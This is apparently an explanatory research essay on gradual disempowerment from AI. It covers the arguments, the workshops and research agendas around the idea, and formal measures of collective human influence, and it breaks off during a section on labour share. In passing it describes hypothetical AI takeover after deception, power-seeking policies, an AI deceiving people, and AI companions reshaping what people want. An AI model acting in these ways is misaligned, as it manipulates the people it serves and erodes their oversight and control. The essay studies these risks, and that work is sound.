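# Open research questions in gradual disempowerment and structural risk from AI

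## Gradual disempowerment, structural risk and the lists of open questions

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, as artificial intelligence replaces their work and judgment, without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the hypothesis and stated it most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that the loss could become permanent even if every AI system did what its operator wanted, and that it could plausibly end in human extinction. Most earlier work on catastrophic risk from AI had dealt with people using AI as a weapon or with AI systems turning against their makers. The idea has spread slowly, and CBS News still covered it in October 2026 under the headline *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

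### Structural risk

The hypothesis describes a structural risk, meaning a risk that arises from how AI changes incentives and the balance of power. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) distinguish structural risk from the more familiar categories of misuse and accidents. Misuse is somebody using AI to do harm, for instance by faking a video to disrupt an election. An accident is an AI system behaving in a way its makers did not intend. They point out that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies aimed at that step.

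Their clearest example is a car crash. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed somebody, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors', and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

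As a rough test, then, the cause of a risk is structural if changing the behaviour of any one person or firm would leave the risk about the same. The categories overlap, since the Uber crash was also an accident, and the label is mostly useful for helping regulators decide where to look. Competition shaped how Uber's engineers built their car, but AI can also reshape competition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe already gave the example of labour displacement, where AI may make it increasingly attractive to replace workers with capital. The idea of gradual disempowerment extends that example much further.

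### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues write about societal systems, which are large systems, such as the economy, culture or the state, that people shape and that shape people's lives. They call a system aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want.

1. Today's societal systems are fairly well aligned. They broadly reward and produce what people want, though nothing in their nature guarantees it.
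2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate human acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both of these weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
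5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the rest.
6. If they drift far enough, and together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps not even enough to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that systems which need people less will serve them less. It would be weaker without the claim that AI will follow bad incentives harder, but it would still hold. The claim that the systems are interdependent is meant to answer an obvious objection, that a state that still serves people could protect them from an economy that doesn't. The last step is partly a value judgment, and some people who accept all the earlier steps reject it.

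The paper illustrates the present arrangement with coffee. Anyone in a rich area can buy some because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, mostly acting in their own interests, maintain a long chain of production and transport. Customers who boycott a brand and baristas who go on strike influence that chain deliberately. This is explicit alignment, in which people act deliberately to keep a societal system serving them. Usually, though, the coffee arrives without anyone directing the chain. Cafés serve customers because customers have money, which they have mainly because they can do useful work. Implicit alignment is this tendency of a system to serve people because it needs their labour and thought to function. The paper cites two American figures to show how much the economy depends on implicit alignment: consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and labour's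 share of GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century.

If AI does the growing, shipping and brewing, wages stop being the main way money reaches people. Implicit alignment then fades, and much of explicit alignment fades as a result. Strikes put little pressure on an employer who can use AI instead, and boycotts only work if customers have money to withhold.

Kulveit and colleagues find the same dependence in government. States need people to pay taxes, serve in armies and police forces, and staff offices, and soldiers and officials can refuse an order. Rentier states, which live off oil revenue or similar income, depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them. In culture, ideas need people to take them up, and an idea that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. Once AI systems can create ideas and pass them to each other, even an idea that is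 disastrous for people could persist.

The evidence for this central step is thin. Rentier states are the best available case, but they still need human soldiers and officials, so they test only part of the claim. "Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that implicit alignment is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen its absence. For the same reason, nobody knows how much of the decent behaviour of states and markets comes from needing people, and how much from law, habit or conviction. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at Toronto and co-author of the paper, leans heavily towards need. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because the states needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth.

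The paper argues that people who decline to hand work over to AI will lose to those who do. A firm that insists on close human oversight decides more slowly than its rivals. Anyone can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers of people also face minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions that do not apply to machines. Even before AI can do the work, firms and students stop investing in skills they expect it to take over, which makes the replacement more likely. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* adds that early adopters would experience this as success. Trouble would show later, for example when a corporate board overrules its AI adviser and the share price plummets.

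Economists commonly object that, by the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, so there should always be some wage at which it pays to employ a person. Duvenaud accepts the principle but replies, in the 80,000 Hours interview, that dealing with people has costs, which can exceed what their work is worth. He observes that nobody wants to hire 12-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that machines might eventually do any job for less than it costs to feed a person. These points leave the timing open, and Wiblin thinks mass unemployment could take quite a while.

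### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Throughout the paper, how bad the outcome would be depends on whether disempowerment is relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people are no poorer in absolute terms, but they control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. The economy booms and people live well from shares they own or from a basic income, while more and more economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural version to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In the political version, elections and parliaments remain, but politicians turn to AI for advice on what to legislate, how to write it and what the existing law is.

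Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. In the economic version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities become unaffordable even though the world is producing more than ever. Suppliers may also drop goods that the remaining human customers cannot pay for. In the political version, the state no longer needs its citizens and comes to treat them as a nuisance or a threat.

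Critics often reply that the economy will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. They accept that disempowerment would be relative but deny that it would be absolute. Their argument works much better for goods that growth makes plentiful than for land. It also leaves open whether people with dwindling influence could defend even a comfortable share, which depends on feedback loops discussed later. The authors think relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss even if living standards never fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. However, 80,000 Hours notes that some versions of apparent disempowerment could look like a utopia, with happy people in a society that benevolent AI systems manage for them, though it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is.

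Gradual disempowerment is easy to confuse with three other dangers. A sudden takeover requires AI systems that pursue their own goals and act abruptly, perhaps after a period of deception, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen with obedient AI. A power grab, such as a coup carried out with AI, requires a small group of people who intend it. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, is closer to gradual disempowerment. It describes harms from AI that pile up and weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment requires no trigger or collapse, since the economy and the state may run better than before. The dangers could also merge. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he thinks the most likely course is a slow loss of influence that continues until much of the military is automated, followed by a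 coup or something like it.

### Who has published questions

The 2025 paper names three research priorities: distinguishing AI that augments human abilities from AI that displaces human influence, finding the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically compromised, and working out how to measure whether an intervention works.

Four months later, Raymond Douglas published a much longer list, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, on the forum LessWrong (Raymond D, 2025). It ranges from essays on nineteenth-century Japan to a new branch of game theory. Douglas described the list as favoring breadth over depth, and thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours.

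The rest came from a series of workshops on the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do essentially all the work people do. The first took place in July 2025 beside ICML, a machine learning conference. Schaeffer (2025), who attended, names the organisers in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* as Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit, who all co-wrote the paper. The second followed in San Diego in December 2025, and the organisers announced the third for May 2026 in Berkeley.

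The same handful of people wrote the paper, drew up the projects and convened the first meeting, so the lists are not independent, and agreement between them is weak evidence that a question matters. Critics have at least been able to speak at the workshops. In July 2025 the political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI answered with a model in which, with only two states, some equilibrium preserves citizens' welfare.

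The December meeting's announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, also made a large assumption, that people will be able to control or align advanced AI, and asked what comes next. This isolates the problem. Raymond D asks for the opposite exercise, in which somebody works through gradual disempowerment, misaligned AI, coups and rapid AI self-improvement together, since a remedy for one may worsen another. For example, Douglas guesses that putting all frontier AI work into a single nationalised laboratory would probably reduce racing between developers, and with it the risk of misalignment, but might make a coup more likely.

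### What the lists ask

The most basic question is what collective human influence is. Kulveit and colleagues admit that what it means for a large, complex system to serve individuals needs clarifying. Douglas explains that the question is hard to answer because what people want and vote for depends heavily on the institutions and culture around them. Looking only at the whole, one can miss this and say that people are the civilisation and therefore cannot lose control of it, while looking only at the parts leads to the conclusion that more democracy would fix everything. The announcement of the first workshop, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, raised the related question of whether agency will come to operate at ever larger scales.

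Another widely raised question is how to measure gradual disempowerment. The paper sketches metrics for the economy, culture and politics. Raymond D wants a representative set of indicators, some allowance for what is important but hard to measure, and a version that governments can use, even though governments may have reasons to reduce human influence. He also worries that an indicator will stop being informative once people start optimizing for it. He said that developing these measures was the project he most wished he could do himself, but that he was making no effort to do it. The July 2025 workshop also asked what evidence could tell us which trajectory we are on.

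A smaller group of questions concerns individual users of AI. Douglas asks for more research on how talking to AI changes people, arguing that social media algorithms had structural effects nobody expected. At the July workshop, Tianyi Qiu of Peking University presented empirical work on one such effect, in which language models influence what people write and the resulting loop entrenches a belief or practice.

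The paper makes finding thresholds a priority, which raises questions about feedback loops and whether losses can be reversed. Questions at the first workshop included whether future civilisations fall into several qualitatively different basins of attraction, states towards which a society drifts and from which it does not easily escape, and whether Malthusian conditions, in which growing numbers compete for resources until little is left over, make it hard to preserve values that bring no competitive advantage. Raymond D warns against reducing everything to competition, since a drug can lead people to harm themselves without giving anyone a competitive advantage. He wants to know which parts of the problem would remain under a world government strong enough to regulate competition.

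One alignment research question at the July workshop was whether aligning individual AIs to individual people could be enough to solve global coordination problems. Duvenaud regards such AI as the biggest reason for hope, because it could warn people and advise them well. But he told 80,000 Hours that it might fall short, because people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as before a world war. Governments also may not let citizens have AI loyal enough to help them organise against the government. Douglas's list adds more technical items, including tests that reward AI for working well with a person, and theories of how groups and their members influence each other.

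The later workshops focused more on institutions. In December 2025 the organisers asked what could redistribute economic power in a politically stable way, and how to keep people involved in government when the machine alternative is more efficient and of higher quality. The 2026 announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, included questions about how political systems can adapt to a world where humans are no longer necessary, and what it would look like for AIs to be independent economic actors. The paper's third priority, measuring whether interventions work, is also relevant here because choosing between institutions requires a way to compare them.

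Douglas also suggests studying how power shifted in past upheavals, such as company rule in India or the fairly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy, and asking why Norway has turned out differently from other oil states. He proposes simulating societies of hundreds of AI agents to see which ideas spread among them. He also wants someone to work out the best versions of the main counterarguments and the extra assumptions each one needs. One is that people can keep pace with AIs by copying their strategies, much as a small investor buys an index fund. Another is that humanity will have every incentive to solve the problem anyway, so it deserves no special effort now.

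The question underlying all of these is whether there is a good outcome to aim for. Douglas said in May 2025 that looking for coherent, feasible and positive futures was roughly his main focus. That August, in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud wrote that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI, and that the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* repeats this assessment and his call to gather the open questions and build a research field around them.

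On this view, property rights are an unreliable safeguard. Douglas does not expect them to protect human influence by default, and in December 2025 Duvenaud explained in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* how they could erode. The May 2026 announcement still included the question of whether any equilibrium preserves human values that are not competitive. It also listed one talk with a more hopeful title, "A typical, reasonably-good future", by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had warned in 2019 that machine learning could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe".

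## What counts as collective human influence

People have collective influence, roughly, to the degree that what they want affects what societal systems do. This definition leaves open a choice between two standards, whether systems give people what they want and whether people can influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues rely on both. Today the two mostly go together, but a system could give people everything they want without giving them any say, and people with a say might use it badly.

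There are at least four candidate definitions:

1. Satisfaction: people have influence to the degree that outcomes match what they want.
2. Difference: people have influence to the degree that outcomes would change if they wanted or did something else.
3. Options: people have influence to the degree that they could bring about many different outcomes if they tried.
4. Contestability: people have influence to the degree that they can understand decisions, challenge them and get them changed.

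Satisfaction is the easiest of the four to survey and the weakest. A farmer who wants rain and gets it has no influence over the weather. Satisfaction is still hard to drop altogether, because influence is of little use to people if it never gets them what they want.

### Making a difference: voting power

The best-developed measure of how much difference a person makes comes from the study of voting. The Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose devised in 1946 and John Banzhaf reinvented in 1965, measures how often a voter is decisive, meaning that a winning coalition would lose if that voter left. A voter's index is the number of coalitions in which they are decisive, divided by the sum of these numbers for all voters.

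Suppose three blocs share 100 votes and a motion needs 51 to pass. Two of the blocs consist of people, and AI systems run the third.

| Votes (human, human, AI) | Coalitions that win | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 25, 45 | Any two blocs, or all three | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 26, 24, 50 | The AI bloc with at least one human bloc | 1/5, 1/5, 3/5 |
| 25, 20, 55 | The AI bloc, alone or with anyone | 0, 0, 1 |

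If two blocs of people hold 30 and 25 votes and an AI bloc holds 45, no bloc can win alone, but any two can win together. Both members of a pair are decisive, because the pair loses if either one leaves, and no bloc is decisive when all three agree. Each bloc is therefore decisive in two combinations. If ten votes then move from people to AI, the AI bloc can win alone, and the people's remaining 45 votes can't change the outcome.

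The index would give very little warning of this. If the two human blocs split the remaining votes as evenly as they can, an AI bloc with anywhere from 2 to 49 votes has a third of the voting power. Its share jumps to three fifths at 50 votes and to 100% at 51.

The example also shows why "collective" is a difficult word. If the human blocs, with 30 and 25 votes, act separately, they hold two thirds of the voting power between them. If they always vote together, they have 55 votes and the AI bloc has no power. After the ten-point shift, the human blocs can't decide anything even if they agree. How much power people have lost depends on whether one treats humanity as a single actor, which held all of it before the shift, or as separate blocs, which held two thirds.

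Critics of the index object that it assumes every coalition is equally likely. Real voters have allies and enemies. For example, if the two human blocs oppose each other on every motion, the AI bloc decides every vote with only 45 votes. The index also requires known voting weights and a yes-or-no question. Parliaments and shareholder meetings have both, but most of the economy and nearly all of culture have neither.

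### Having options: empowerment and POWER

Owning a corkscrew seems better than not owning one, even for somebody with no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had proposed in 2005 for organisms and robots. The idea is that being prepared is useful whatever one later turns out to need. Empowerment treats the world as a communication channel, in which an agent sends a message through its actions and receives it later through its sensors. The calculation has three steps:

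1. Choose a rule for picking actions, usually with some randomness in it.
2. Work out how much the later state would reveal about which actions the agent took. This quantity is the mutual information between actions and later states, in bits.
3. Try every possible rule and keep the largest result, which is the capacity of the channel.

In symbols, empowerment is the maximum over p(a) of I(A; S′), where p(a) is the rule for picking actions, A the actions and S′ the later state. If each action always has the same effect, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach, so eight reachable outcomes make three bits. At zero bits, nothing the agent does has an effect it can perceive, which Salge and colleagues regard as equivalent to death. Empowerment describes what an agent could do, whether or not it does it.

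Empowerment involves no goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to know whether AI systems would tend to seek power, and they defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their measure, which they write POWER, also takes three steps:

1. Take a reward function, which gives every state of the world a number for how good it is. This stands for one goal.
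2. Work out how well a perfect planner with that goal could do from the current state. Leave out the reward for the current state itself, over which the agent has no control.
3. Repeat this over a wide range of reward functions and take the average.

The formula is POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]. Here s is the current state, R(s) is its reward, and V\* is the highest total reward a planner can expect from s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction keeps the result finite as the planner looks further ahead.

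Suppose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can stay where it is or move somewhere else and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. These results depend on which goals are included in the average. If the only goal is to reach the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues deal with this by proving results that hold for most ways of weighting the goals. Anyone applying POWER to a society would still have to decide which human goals to include, and that can't be decided mathematically.

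Assuming a perfect planner can also overstate an agent's power. A perfect planner would buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues describe an agent with five possible final states, two of which it can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With random rewards, a perfect planner gets the best of five draws, which is 5/6 on average. An agent that doesn't know how to reach the two hidden states gets the best of three, or 3/4, and one that acts at random gets 1/2. They therefore offer a second version of POWER that replaces the perfect planner with the best plan the agent knows, which is clearly a better measure for people.

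### Adding up over people

Empowerment and POWER each describe a single agent. Heitzig and Potham built a measure for whole populations in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They meant it as an objective for AI systems, but it also works as a definition of collective human influence.

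Heitzig and Potham's measure starts with one person and a list of goals the person might have. For each goal, it calculates the probability that the person would succeed if they tried, given how people actually behave, with their habits, mistakes and limited information. Goals that take longer to reach count for less. The measure uses possible goals because actual goals change and nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour.

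The next step is to square these chances, add them up and take the base-2 logarithm. Somebody who can reliably choose among eight outcomes has three bits of power. Squaring gives more weight to reliable options, so a choice between two certain outcomes gives one bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, where the person can get any of four outcomes with a chance of 1/2, gives none. More options can also mean less power, since people who face too many start choosing badly. By contrast, an AI that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as possible.

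Heitzig and Potham combine individual people's power into one number by computing −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where I is each person's power in bits, the sum runs over everyone, and ξ sets how strongly inequality counts. With ξ at 1, a person with no power adds 1 to the sum, a person with one bit adds 1/2, and an all-powerful person adds nothing. A smaller sum gives a higher result, which is better. The result is often negative, and they suggest reading negative values as a measure of disempowerment.

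If 100 people have no power at all, their total is −6.64 bits. Giving ten of them unlimited power raises the total only to −6.49, while giving all 100 a single yes-or-no choice (one bit each) raises it to −5.64. At this setting, no gain to one other person who already has at least one bit can make up for taking away somebody's last yes-or-no choice, but large enough gains to two others can. For that loss to outweigh any gains to everybody else alive, if each of them started with one bit, ξ would have to be about 33.

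The final step combines these totals over future moments, with less weight on later ones. It penalises uncertainty about the future and uneven power over time, so a century of great power doesn't easily make up for a century of none.

This is the most complete formal definition of human power available, but it doesn't capture collective power or power relative to AI, both of which matter for gradual disempowerment. It adds up what individuals can do for themselves, but people can get much of what they want, such as a peace treaty, only by acting together. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could define a group's power through its collective goals, but they don't develop the idea. They also note that AI following their objective might gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it understands. Total human power, as they measure it, would still rise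 throughout, so the measure would not reveal relative disempowerment. The Banzhaf index has the opposite weakness because it measures only shares of power.

### Understanding and contesting decisions

Contestability has no comparably precise formula. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines meaningful agency as people's practical ability, through appropriate institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. This definition does not require anyone to supervise every action or understand every component. The paper represents agency as a number between 0 and 1, but explains that this only establishes which end of the scale means more agency. It leaves open how influence should be distributed among people and which decisions they must be able to challenge.

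The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* adds that people are less empowered if they are less able to predict what a system will do. People can predict a system's decisions without controlling them, but it is hard for them to object to a decision they couldn't foresee.

Contestability isn't enough on its own either. If an appeals office hears every complaint and rejects them all, people have a procedure but no influence. Contestability adds the ability to change an arrangement later, which can let people repair many other failures, including a poor choice of measure.

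### Five hard cases

The four definitions agree about ordinary cases, such as a town that votes for a bridge and gets one. They disagree about stranger ones.

| Case | Satisfaction | Difference | Options | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A remote control for the universe with unlabelled buttons | Only by luck | Enormous | Enormous, unless knowledge counts | None |
| Well-kept people under benevolent machines | High | None over the society's course | Many, while the machines help | Little |
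| A faithful AI delegate | High | Full, if it follows changes of mind | Many | Depends on whether people can dismiss it |
| A person whose wants AI has shaped | High | Full on the surface | Unchanged | Low if the shaping was hidden |
| Ten people who hold all human influence | Up to the ten | Full for humanity as one bloc | Almost none for most people | Only for the ten |

The remote control example comes from the same forum post, which points out that a person with such a device isn't particularly empowered if they have no idea what the buttons do. Their empowerment in the technical sense would still be huge, because every button would change the world.

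Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig prove a version of this in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026). In their example, a person has four possible goals and three moves, and an AI assistant decides what the controls do. If the assistant connects the controls to seven switches unrelated to the goals, the person has 9 bits of empowerment but cannot reach any goal. If it connects them to the goals instead, the person can reach all four but has only 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the switches.

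In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' other example, a person has two goals and buttons that work 90% of the time, until somebody swaps the buttons so that their labels are wrong. They measure goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happens. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits after the swap, while the chance of success falls from 90% to zero.

Goal revelation is close to a formal version of the rough definition of influence, that what people want makes a difference, so the swapped controls show a flaw in that definition. What the person wants strongly affects what happens, but always in the wrong direction. A definition also has to require that outcomes move towards what people want.

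The paper proves that a good enough chance of reaching one's goals guarantees some goal revelation, and that goal revelation guarantees some empowerment, but neither guarantee works in reverse. In 1,000 randomly generated environments with no useless switches or swapped controls, empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same situation only 58% of the time, so the choice of formula matters even in cases that weren't designed to produce different results.

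The owner of the remote control could also be wrong about how much control they have. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. Someone whose remote has unlabelled buttons has a lot of objective empowerment but little subjective empowerment. Gradual disempowerment might well produce the reverse, in which citizens still believe that their votes decide things when they no longer do. Surveys that ask people how much influence they have would then overstate it.

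In Iain Banks's Culture novels, people live in comfort and freedom in a society looked after by vastly more intelligent machines called Minds. A commenter on the forum post asked whether these people are empowered, pets, or both, and noted that they have no actual power over the Minds. They do extremely well on satisfaction and options. They would also score highly on Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, which takes the machines' behaviour as given and counts whatever the machines would help a person do as that person's own power.

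One of Heitzig and Potham's models may offer a way to tell the difference. In it, a person has one level of power while a robot helps and a lower level while the robot is switched off, and the gap between the two measures the person's dependence on the robot. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could limit this dependence by assuming a small chance that it will begin to act randomly, or even against people's power. In the Culture, the lower level is what people could still do if the Minds stopped cooperating, which is probably close to nothing.

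A faithful delegate is an AI that votes, buys and negotiates exactly as the person it represents would wish. If the AI bloc in the voting example consists of such delegates, people have lost nothing when it reaches 55 votes. Anyone applying the Banzhaf index must therefore first decide whose bloc it is, and the obvious test is whether its votes would change if the people it represents changed their minds. A delegate that works from last year's profile of its owner would fail this test, even though the owner might report being satisfied with it. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise hold that delegation alone is not disempowerment, provided people keep effective decision rights, alternatives and institutions that can revise the arrangement. But owners who are always happy with their delegate may stop checking it and approve whatever it does.

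### When AI shapes what people want

The hardest case is a person whose wants AI has shaped. An AI companion might gradually persuade someone to want little except more time with it, and then provide that time, leaving the person completely satisfied. If influence were defined as the satisfaction of wants, changing what people want would often be the easiest way to increase their influence.

Measuring influence by people's options fails in a different way. Heitzig and Potham count possible goals, so their measure of a woman's power doesn't change if someone talks her out of a goal she could still reach, even though she will never pursue it. One advantage is that an AI gains nothing by narrowing what she wants. But Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI pursuing their objective might deceive people about how others will behave, if accurate beliefs would make everybody less able to reach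 their goals.

Difference is also not enough on its own. What the woman wants still affects what happens, but the AI decided what she wants, so she only passes on its influence. The natural fix is to trace influence back to where wants come from, but everyone's wants have outside causes, including parents, schools, churches and advertisers. If an outside cause were enough to disqualify a want, people would never have had any influence.

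A definition therefore needs to distinguish ordinary upbringing from manipulation. One possible test, based on contestability, is that influence on what people want is acceptable if they can find out how it happened, still endorse the want once they know, and have some way to change whatever shaped them. This test would rule out hidden persuasion but not persuasion so thorough that people endorse it as well, and perhaps no test that relies on a person's own judgment could rule that out.

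For individuals, researchers study a narrower problem called situational disempowerment, in which somebody's beliefs become inaccurate, or their value judgments or actions depart from their own values. This definition assumes the person has their own values to compare with, so it is much harder to apply over a generation, because people who grew up with AI would have no earlier values to depart from. It may be more practical to ask whether people still shape AI about as much as AI shapes them. Mutual influence looks more like ordinary cultural change, while influence that runs only from AI to people looks like a loss, even if everybody is content.

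### When ten people hold all the influence

Kulveit and colleagues observe that the debate about AI and power often concerns concentration in the hands of a few people, but that power could also pass to AI systems at people's expense. If ten people controlled every AI system and every government, humanity as a whole would have lost no power to machines, and if it were counted as one bloc, it would have complete voting power. Heitzig and Potham's total, however, would be scarcely higher than if nobody had any power.

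Both results are reasonable because they answer different questions. Calling ten people's influence "collective" stretches the word. But a single number that combined the human share of influence with its spread among people would make a coup and a slow handover to machines look alike, though they have different causes and call for different remedies. It seems better to report the share and the spread separately.

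### Does influence matter in itself?

Whether the people of the Culture have lost anything depends on why influence matters. Kulveit and colleagues hold that it matters in itself. The other view is that it matters because people who can strike, vote or revolt can stop others from mistreating them. On that view, people would lose nothing by giving up control if something else protected them equally well.

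Several moral traditions support the first view. Heitzig and Potham note that philosophers have argued from good consequences, duty and virtue that people ought to empower others. Their own measure is inspired by Amartya Sen's capability approach, which measures well-being by what people are able to do and be. None of this shows that people need influence over the course of civilisation, rather than just over their own lives.

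An obvious objection is that hardly anyone has that kind of influence now. The reader who raised the Culture in the replies to the forum post also asked whether modern societies empower the typical person. If a good life required influence over civilisation, most people so far would not have had one. The best reply is that people have this influence jointly even though almost nobody has it alone, just as an electorate can remove a government although no single vote can. But this reply makes the value of influence belong to humanity as a group, which people who think that only individuals matter will not accept.

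An intermediate position is that having influence is part of what makes people well off. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, which suggests that being stuck in situations where one's actions have random effects, or none, can damage mental health. It also cites experiments with a control task, in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more empowerment. This is decent evidence that people need control over their immediate surroundings, but weak evidence about collective influence. People in the Culture would have plenty of control over their daily lives, and citizens today can be on the losing side of every election without becoming helpless.

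The research question depends on why influence matters. If it matters because it protects people, researchers can ask when welfare starts to fall after people lose bargaining power. They can also look for substitutes, such as constitutional rights or AI that reliably cares about people, and compare how long each would last. They need to measure influence only so far as it predicts how people will fare. On this view, a society that gave up control but kept dependable protection would count as a success.

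If human influence matters in itself, measures of income, health and happiness cannot show whether disempowerment has happened, so the definition has to work without them. People who hold this view also need to say how much welfare people should give up to keep control. For example, if human officials run hospitals worse than AI would, some patients will die because humans were kept in charge.

The two views differ most about a world where the guardian's goodwill is certain, and nobody knows how to make it certain. While it is in doubt, people who want protection have a strong reason to keep the power to change course, as do people who value influence for its own sake. The protective view is a better place to begin research, because many groups in history have lost bargaining power, and researchers can check how they fared afterward. But researchers should record influence and welfare separately,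 because in a combined measure, prosperity would hide a loss of influence.

### Augmentation and displacement

Given these cases, a usable definition would have to distinguish influence from luck and from power that lasts only while AI systems cooperate. It would also have to account for how people came to want what they want. Most importantly, it would have to distinguish AI that augments people from AI that displaces them, because figures on AI use don't show the difference.

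*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this complaint about many proposed measures, arguing that if everybody uses AI to write all their code, they aren't necessarily disempowered in an important sense. Kulveit and colleagues compare AI with the calculator, which took over arithmetic but left people to understand which sums to do and why. AI increasingly does the sums and also decides which ones are worth doing.

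According to the forum post, an artist is empowered if they can realise a particular vision, whereas prompting the AI of the time was more like curation, choosing among things somebody else had made. One reply compares a piano with a program for editing sound waves directly. The program can produce any sound and the piano only a small range, but the piano is far more useful to most composers because it suits the way people think and play. In terms of the formal measures, the program makes more outcomes reachable, while the piano gives composers a better chance of reaching the ones they want.

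This suggests a first test, which is whether the result changes to match when the person wants something different and the AI stays the same. If a programmer asks for a different program and gets it, AI has augmented her. AI has displaced her if she merely approves a product that would be much the same with anyone else in her place, even if she keeps her job title and likes the result.

The test is necessary but not sufficient, because it leaves out bargaining power. If the programmer can get any software she describes, she has more control over what she makes than any programmer before her. But if her employer can get the same software without her, she has no leverage over the firm. A second test is whether anyone else would have to change their plans if the person were gone. Before AI, someone who passed the first test in their work usually passed the second too, because work that followed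 a person's wishes needed that person to do it. AI makes it possible to pass the first test but fail the second.

The second test matters more for gradual disempowerment, because implicit alignment depends on people being needed. Passing the first still helps, since people who can get what they ask for from AI may be better at organising, arguing and building alternatives. Whether this gain outweighs the influence people lose by being needed less is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between an individual and a population. For example, every worker in an industry could become more capable with AI while the industry stopped needing any of them.

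## How to measure human influence in the economy, culture and the state

To find out whether people as a whole are losing influence, researchers need figures they can collect year after year. Kulveit and colleagues proposed a first set in 2025. For the economy, they suggested tracking labour's share of GDP, AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Their main indicator for culture is the proportion of widely consumed content that people create, rather than AI. For the state, they proposed tracking the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and the security forces, and how much elections and similar mechanisms still influence outcomes.

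Many of these systems have no external reference point for measuring human influence. A thermometer maker can check a thermometer in boiling water, but there is no society with an agreed level of human influence against which to check an indicator. Official statistics cover labour share far better than any other proposed indicator, so it is a good test of how much we can learn from a single figure.

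### Labour share

The labour share is the percentage of economic output that workers receive as pay and benefits. It matters here because an economy that needs people less will probably pay them a smaller share. In *Estimating the U.S. labor share*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains how it calculates the headline American figure:

1. Add up what employees earn, including benefits.
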